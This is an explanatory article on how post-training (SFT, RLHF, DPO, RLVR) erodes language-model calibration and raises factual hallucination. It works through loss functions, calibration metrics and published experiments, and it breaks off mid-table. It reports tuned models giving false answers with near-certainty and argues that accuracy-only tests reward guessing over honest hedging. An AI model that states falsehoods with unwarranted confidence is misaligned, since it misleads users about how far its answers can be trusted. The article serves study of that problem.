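# Why fine-tuning and RLHF can make language models overconfident and prone to factual hallucination

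## Calibration, hallucination and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by picking one token at a time according to those probabilities. Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. Pre-training fits the network to a very large body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training can also make the model's confidence in its answers match their accuracy less closely. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy on average. Factual hallucination occurs when a model produces a plausible but false statement of fact.

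Developers rarely publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration and name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

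### What each stage rewards

Pre-training minimises the next-token loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after the preceding text. A token that received 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that received 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall, the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true ones.

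*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training proper uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then adds 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering text, and a third phase uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. For the larger model, these three phases took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so a recent "base model" has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, which makes any comparison between models before and after post-training harder to interpret.

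Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next, using the same loss as before on prompts paired with example answers. In its training runs, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) computes this loss only on the tokens of the assistant's reply. The objective rewards reproducing the example answer, whether or not the base model could have produced it by itself. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts and 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out examples showed that the models began to overfit after one pass, but further passes still improved human ratings. Held-out loss penalises confident mistakes on new text, so a developer who keeps training because ratings are improving may make such mistakes worse without seeing it in the ratings.

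Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons instead of example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. The reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

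$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The objective rewards responses that the contractors would prefer, so it rewards truth only as far as they noticed and valued it. When criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

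Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dispensed with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective and rearranges it, so that the language model's own probabilities do the work of the reward. The loss on one preference pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

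Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, with the largest steps on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. The formula depends only on this gap and does not tie either probability to how often answers of that sort are true.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the reference solution to a mathematics problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

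Developers combine these stages in different ways. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while a variant called RL-Zero applies RLVR directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues release the model at the end of each stage, so outsiders can measure what that stage changed.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers must measure a model's confidence before they can compare it with accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods into three families: token probability, agreement among repeated samples, and confidence stated in words. Studies often call all three "confidence", but they can give very different results for the same model.

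Token probability is the probability of the answer's exact text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, often with a correction for length. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. It is harder to use for free text, because one answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France, for which a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those strings have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, the most likely string has a token probability of 50%, although the model names Paris 95% of the time.

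A researcher can recover the 95% by asking the same question many times, sampling answers according to the model's own probabilities, grouping them by meaning and taking the share that falls in the largest group. Nakkiran and colleagues call this share semantic confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related measure, semantic entropy, which is based on how widely the samples spread across the groups. Neither measure involves checking the answers against an outside source. If the training text has made a popular misconception by far the most likely answer, nearly every sample will contain it, and agreement will be high even though the answer is false.

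Stated confidence is the figure, such as "80%", that a model writes beside its answer when asked. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that this figure is itself a sequence of tokens, and that ordinary training does not explicitly fit it to the model's accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, however, a well-chosen request for a numerical score can yield better calibration in RLHF-tuned models than token probabilities, which post-training may have distorted.

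Part of this conflict comes from how confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. With the bare question, the average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-and-dataset combinations; with the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. A finding that a model is overconfident by token probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same models, which complicates comparisons of models before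 and after tuning, because changing the prompt can shift their scores by different amounts.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count hedging and refusal as signals of confidence, because users see these but not the token probabilities.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from that ideal. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and computes

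$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten with 50% confidence and gets five right. The first bin contributes $\tfrac{10}{20}\times|0.6-0.9|=0.15$ and the second contributes nothing, so the ECE is 0.15. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy does show this. Here they are 70% and 55%, so the model is overconfident.

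ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on the choice of bins, though in Kim and Kang's comparison of stated and token confidence a different estimator moved the result by at most 0.027, against 0.287 for a different prompt. More seriously, a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. That is useless to anyone who wants to know which answers to check. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

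$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2,$$

with $y_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when each confidence equals the true chance of being right.

Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table uses the same twenty answers as the example, with only their confidence changed.

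| Confidence in the group with 6 of 10 right | Confidence in the group with 5 of 10 right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.55 |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Raising confidence levels of 60% and 50% to 90% and 80% adds 30 points to each. This makes calibration much worse but does not change the ranking. The error is easy to repair because the scores still indicate which answers are more likely to be correct.

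The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores, called logits, by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. Practitioners choose $T$ using held-out data with known answers. Scaling doesn't change the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. If the twenty questions each had two possible answers, a $T$ of about 5.4 would lower the 90% to 60%, leave the 50% unchanged and bring the ECE to zero. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%.

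No single value of $T$ can correct a model that is too sure about obscure people and too hesitant about chemistry. Rescaling also can't help when confidence is near 100% for every answer, because it no longer separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. When Kim and Kang changed the prompt, the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, which means the order of the answers had changed and not just the scale. If post-training raises confidence uniformly, a developer can undo the change afterward, but restoring lost discrimination requires other information or more training.

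### One question, three different faults

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Each of the three replies is an error because it is false. Each is also a hallucination as Kalai and colleagues define it, because it is a plausible falsehood. "The 45th of March" would be an error too, but hardly a plausible one. Overconfidence depends on how much confidence went with the dates and how often dates given with that confidence are right, which takes many questions to establish. This example also gives conflicting signs of how confident the model was. The three samples gave three different dates, which suggests low confidence, but a bare date reads as a claim to knowledge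 when the instruction was to answer only if known.

If the reply had been "perhaps 3 July, but that is a guess", it would still have been an error, but whether it would have been a hallucination is disputed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for confident incorrect answers, and finds that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it that way. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), from Google Research, also favours this definition. It argues that if every error counts, a model that cannot perfectly tell its true answers from its false ones must either withhold good information or risk misleading people, whereas if only confident errors count, the model can avoid both by expressing its doubt honestly. The narrower definition fits what goes wrong for users, but it is harder to apply to existing results. *Do Large Language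 Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that the usual evaluations check only whether an answer is correct, and so treat a hedged mistake like a confident one. The broader definition, a plausible false statement of fact, therefore remains the practical one for most experiments, though some fine-tuning studies count only questions that the model answered correctly beforehand.

The task also matters. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. This is evidence that InstructGPT is more faithful to a supplied text, but it does not show how RLHF affects closed-book question answering, where the model has only its parameters to rely on.

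A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. For example, a model with no information about anyone's birthday might assign equal probability to each of 365 dates. It would be perfectly calibrated, because its confidence in any date would be about 0.3% and it would be right about 0.3% of the time. But if it had to answer with only a date, almost every answer would be plausible and false.

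## Why pre-trained models start out calibrated and still make things up

A base model owes its calibration to the loss it minimises. Suppose a model often meets questions with two possible answers, and the answer it favours is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer probability $q$, its expected log loss is

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q).$$

| Probability on the favoured answer | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Expected loss |
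|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.848 |

The expected loss is lowest at the true probability, 0.6. Raising the prediction to 0.9 would lower the loss by 0.41 on each right answer but raise it by 1.39 on each wrong one. Statisticians call a loss proper when its expected value is lowest at the true probability. A score that only counts right answers lacks this property.

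A network that sees the same examples many times can lower its training loss by putting nearly all its probability on answers it has memorised, while its loss on new examples rises. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why base models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate improves. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning continued long after overfitting began, so it looks more like the classifier case.

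### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated confidence in whole answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated word by word but write mostly gibberish.

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tried to explain why calibration should nevertheless carry over to meanings. They call a model semantically calibrated if, among questions where 70% of its sampled answers share the most common meaning, that meaning is right 70% of the time. Suppose that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every string with that meaning until the total is 60%, and moving the difference to the other answers. The loss on these questions would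 fall by 0.023 on average, the difference between the 0.7 and 0.6 rows of the table.

In general, if $c$ is the model's semantic confidence on a question $x$, such a correction replaces the probability of each string $z$ that has the most common meaning by

$$p'(z\mid x)\propto p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)},$$

leaves the other strings alone, and rescales everything to add up to one. The function $\tau$ may raise some confidence levels and lower others. A model is locally loss-optimal for these corrections if none of them reduces its expected loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to perfect semantic calibration, and they also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when it is close to locally loss-optimal.

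The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which earlier theorems by Błasiok and colleagues support only indirectly. They then consider when the correction is easy. To give fewer answers that mean "Paris", a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before it has produced "Paris", "It's" or "The". It therefore has to estimate at the outset how often its own answer will mean Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that if the network has such estimates at each point in the answer, a small additional circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities. But this proof only covers what a network can represent, and training might still fail to find the circuit. They therefore present as a heuristic their overall prediction that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it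 can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

A researcher can check this condition without an answer key, because the model doesn't have to know which answer is correct. But the questions must resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Testing the prediction on 650 combinations

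The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems, TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. The researchers included five examples in each prompt and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where the wording varied.

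They predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly. Nearly all were, including models with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so weak base models were about as well calibrated as strong ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including one by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), found better calibration in larger models, but those studies measured the probability of a single token.

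The second prediction was that RLHF, DPO and RLVR could break calibration, since none of them minimises a proper loss on text. Many instruction-tuned models were indeed miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. In a more informative comparison within one model family, the researchers tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory that SFT can preserve calibration because it keeps the next-token loss. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and DPO brought new data as well as a new objective, so the change of loss may not explain the whole difference.

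Nakkiran and colleagues also expected chain-of-thought reasoning to break calibration, even in base models, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. On math problems, base models that reasoned first became *under*confident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains reach the right number on question after question, and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the most common answer is nearly always right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the subject matter did not cause the miscalibration.

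To test the proposed cause more directly, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to produce the model's own distribution of final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter came close to that distribution. The adapter fit poorly in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The correlation is in the expected direction, but it comes from 15 combinations on one dataset and doesn't establish whether poor self-prediction causes the miscalibration.

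### Facts that appear once

A calibrated model can still give false answers, as the example of the guessed birthdays showed. Kalai and Vempala used the training data to derive a minimum rate of false answers.

Their theory concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should give "sandwich" a fair probability after "tuna", but if the same model generates sentences like this one, almost every one will describe a lunch that never happened.

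Kalai and Vempala estimate how often a fact will be missing from the training data with a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If half the reports of what people ate for lunch occur exactly once in a corpus, about half of future reports will describe lunches that are not in it. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about half its probability to unseen lunches. It cannot tell which of these took place, and far more of them are imaginary than real, so nearly all of that probability goes to false reports.

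Let $h$ be the share of the model's statements that are false, $\hat m$ the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training documents $n$, and $\mathrm{Mis}$ the miscalibration. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$h\;\ge\;\hat m-\mathrm{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

Here $s$ is defined so that false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least $e^s$. For a million documents and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the last term is 0.006. The formula measures miscalibration by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and comparing those probabilities with how often the statements occur in the source of the training text.

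The bound assumes that documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all of them are true. Kalai and Vempala chose these ideal conditions to show that hallucination arises even without bad data. The more questionable assumption is regularity, which in its basic form makes all unseen statements equally likely to be true and gives them equal expected frequency. (A relaxed version allows limited differences, at the price of a larger correction term.)

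The regularity assumption is reasonable for facts like lunches and birthdays, but it fails where known facts make some unseen statements more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that regularity and the rarity of truth together imply that a model has almost no chance of producing a true statement it has not seen. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results newer than the models' knowledge. Models made more correct discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that occurred only once. So in fields like these, the probability a model assigns to unseen statements produces new truths as well as hallucinations.

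Kalai and Vempala likewise exclude arithmetic and other systematic facts from their theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because most publications are mentioned in several places, which makes $\hat m$ small. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination, although the formula might suggest otherwise. They measure a model's "innovation", the probability it gives to anything outside its training data. They prove that, under the same basic assumptions, any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More data alone does not remove the problem if the model still innovates. In this simplified setting, a model that never hallucinates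 can only repeat statements it has seen.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models with training data of known composition. They first trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records, varying the share of records that occurred once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate well below $\hat m$ does not contradict the bound.

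### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They did so by relating writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a test set in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random from the set $E$ of plausible errors. A language model $\hat p$ can serve as a classifier for this test if one labels a statement valid whenever its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. Without prompts, the theorem is

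$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $V$ is the set of valid statements. The calibration term $\delta$ is $|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, where $A$ contains the statements above the threshold.

The proof considers the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. If it rejects valid statements that make up, say, 10% of the training distribution, the model must put close to 10% of its probability on statements below the threshold, or $\delta$ would be large. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because each is below $1/|E|$,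 and the rest must be on errors. Each kind of failure can occur on only half the test set, which gives the factor of two.

Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small for the same reason that it favours accurate probabilities. If we multiply every probability above the threshold by a number $s$ and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. So whenever $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change in $s$ would lower the loss. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker requirement than a low ECE, since even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it.

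With prompts, the theorem keeps its form, but $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound that depends on the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With probability at least 99%,

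$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$. This assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, besides "I don't know". Birthdays have 364 wrong dates each. If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons, a model with $\delta=0$ will answer falsely at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate, with these numbers, stays below about 20.1%, so the bound leaves little room for improvement.

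The theorem sets a low minimum error rate where valid and invalid statements are easy to tell apart, as with spelling. It also covers mistakes caused by a weak model rather than missing facts. A trigram model uses only the last two words to predict the next one, so it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues infer that DeepSeek-V3's errors came from the model itself rather than from missing facts.

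The work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In addition to the account of pre-training, the paper argues that tests reward guessing.

### Fewer falsehoods, worse calibration

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. By their theorem, it would need a large $\delta$, since "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in the training text. Post-training can therefore reduce falsehoods by moving the model away from the distribution it learned in pre-training.

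A model can produce fewer falsehoods without becoming overconfident. If it gives only the birthdays it has seen many times and declines the rest, it departs from its training text, but its confidence in the dates it does give may match its accuracy perfectly. In OpenAI's GPT-4 plots, calibration worsens after post-training. Kalai and Vempala cite this as consistent with their theory, but they note that the plots cover multiple-choice answers and not the kind of calibration in their bound. The theorems allow post-training to give up calibration in exchange for fewer falsehoods, but whether it does so in a given model has to be measured.

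Miao and Kearns deliberately traded calibration for fewer hallucinations. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a Google model, on synthetic biographies, about 28% of which occurred only once, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% and miscalibration rose, while accuracy on direct questions ended near its level before the repetition. The model had shifted probability towards facts it had already learned well. In two GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of current assistants, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8–10%.

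## How much calibration changes after each training stage

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) mainly studied base models, but it also included a quick experiment on assistants made from those models with RLHF. The probabilities these assistants gave to answers looked very miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 on every test largely fixed this. With two possible answers, that temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. Because the same temperature worked on several unrelated tests, RLHF had probably sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly and left most of their order intact. The paper warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

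OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known plot of calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and treated the probability it gave each answer letter as its confidence. The ECE rose from 0.007 for the pre-trained model to 0.074 after post-training. Because the plot compares only these two models, it doesn't show how much of the change came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from RLHF.

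Other early measurements suggest that the damage depends on how one measures confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generally worsened Llama-70B's token probabilities, both in ECE and in how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, confidence stated in words and then rescaled with a temperature was generally better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with less than half the ECE.

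Later results support the warning about temperature. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measured an ECE of 0.195 for the predicted probabilities of a LLaMA-3.1-8B model after DPO, which temperature scaling reduced only to 0.113. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.252 on medical exam questions for a version of the same base model after SFT and DPO. Temperature also has little effect on wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the maximum temperature.

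### Errors made with near-certainty

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the mistakes that models make with at least 95% confidence, which a filter on confidence would let through. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their official instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 closed-book questions. Of these, 9,758 came from TriviaQA and the rest from PopQA, which was generated from Wikidata and includes many obscure subjects. Each model answered by choosing the most likely token at every step. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which corrects for length.

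| Model | Near-certain errors, base → tuned | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of near-certain errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of that increase reflects a general rise in confidence, because the tuned models also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many right answers at this level. The third column, calculated from the published counts, adjusts for this by showing the share of near-certain answers that were wrong. When they were at least 95% confident, the base models were wrong 3% or 4% of the time, about as often as they should have been, while the tuned models were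 wrong 11% to 26% of the time.

Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' near-certain errors and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty marking doesn't explain the result. Resampling usually didn't expose the errors either. With ten new samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the errors were rigid, meaning that the same wrong name came back. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, which is close to chance.

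The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction because the preprint's tables disagree. Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors rise from 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 (tenfold) in the breakdown by dataset. Tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in the main comparison but raises it by 9 to 15 points on each dataset in the breakdown. This discrepancy in accuracy particularly affects the ECE figures, since a 10-point fall in accuracy could by itself add 0.1 to an overconfident model's ECE.

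### Changed weights or a chat template?

A tuned model normally receives a user's question in a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking and where the assistant's reply begins. A base model usually receives plain text, so when the two models are compared, their prompts differ as well as their weights.

Prompts can greatly affect a model's confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can produce a very different distribution of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

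*The Alignment Paradox* tests three models with the template removed and attributes most of the rise in near-certain errors to the weights, though the counts are less clear.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of the excess that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

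For LLaMA, tuning and the template together added 619 wrong answers given with near-certainty, and removing the template eliminated 529 of them. The template accounts for most of these added errors in two of the three models and about half in the third.

The claim about weights is better supported by ratios. Without the template, tuned Mistral made 13.7 times as many near-certain errors as its base model, and adding the template multiplied that number by a further 1.9. The corresponding factors were 6.0 and 5.9 for LLaMA, and 4.1 and 2.4 for Qwen. The weights therefore contributed the larger factor in Mistral and Qwen, and about the same as the template in LLaMA. Both calculations show that the weights have a substantial effect and that the template's effect is not minor.

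The test also changed more than the template. The base models received an instruction to give only the name, followed by two worked examples. The tuned models without a template received only "Q:", the question and "A:", although the main text describes the two prompts as identical. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a bare question greatly lowered the token scores of tuned models, so losing the instruction may also have reduced confidence. If so, the last column overstates how much the template contributed. A cleaner test would keep the instruction and examples the same for every model and add or remove only the chat markers.

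The distinction between the template's effect and the effect of post-training matters less to someone using the finished assistant. The model learned to reply inside the template during post-training, so the template's effect is partly a result of that training.

### From SFT to DPO to RLVR

Huang, Li and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open model that starts from LLaMA-3.1-8B, to separate the effects of each training stage. Tulu 3's answers stayed about three tokens long across the checkpoints, which makes the confidence scores easier to compare.

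| Stage | Near-certain and right, % of questions | Near-certain and wrong, % of questions | Number of near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 852 | 13% |

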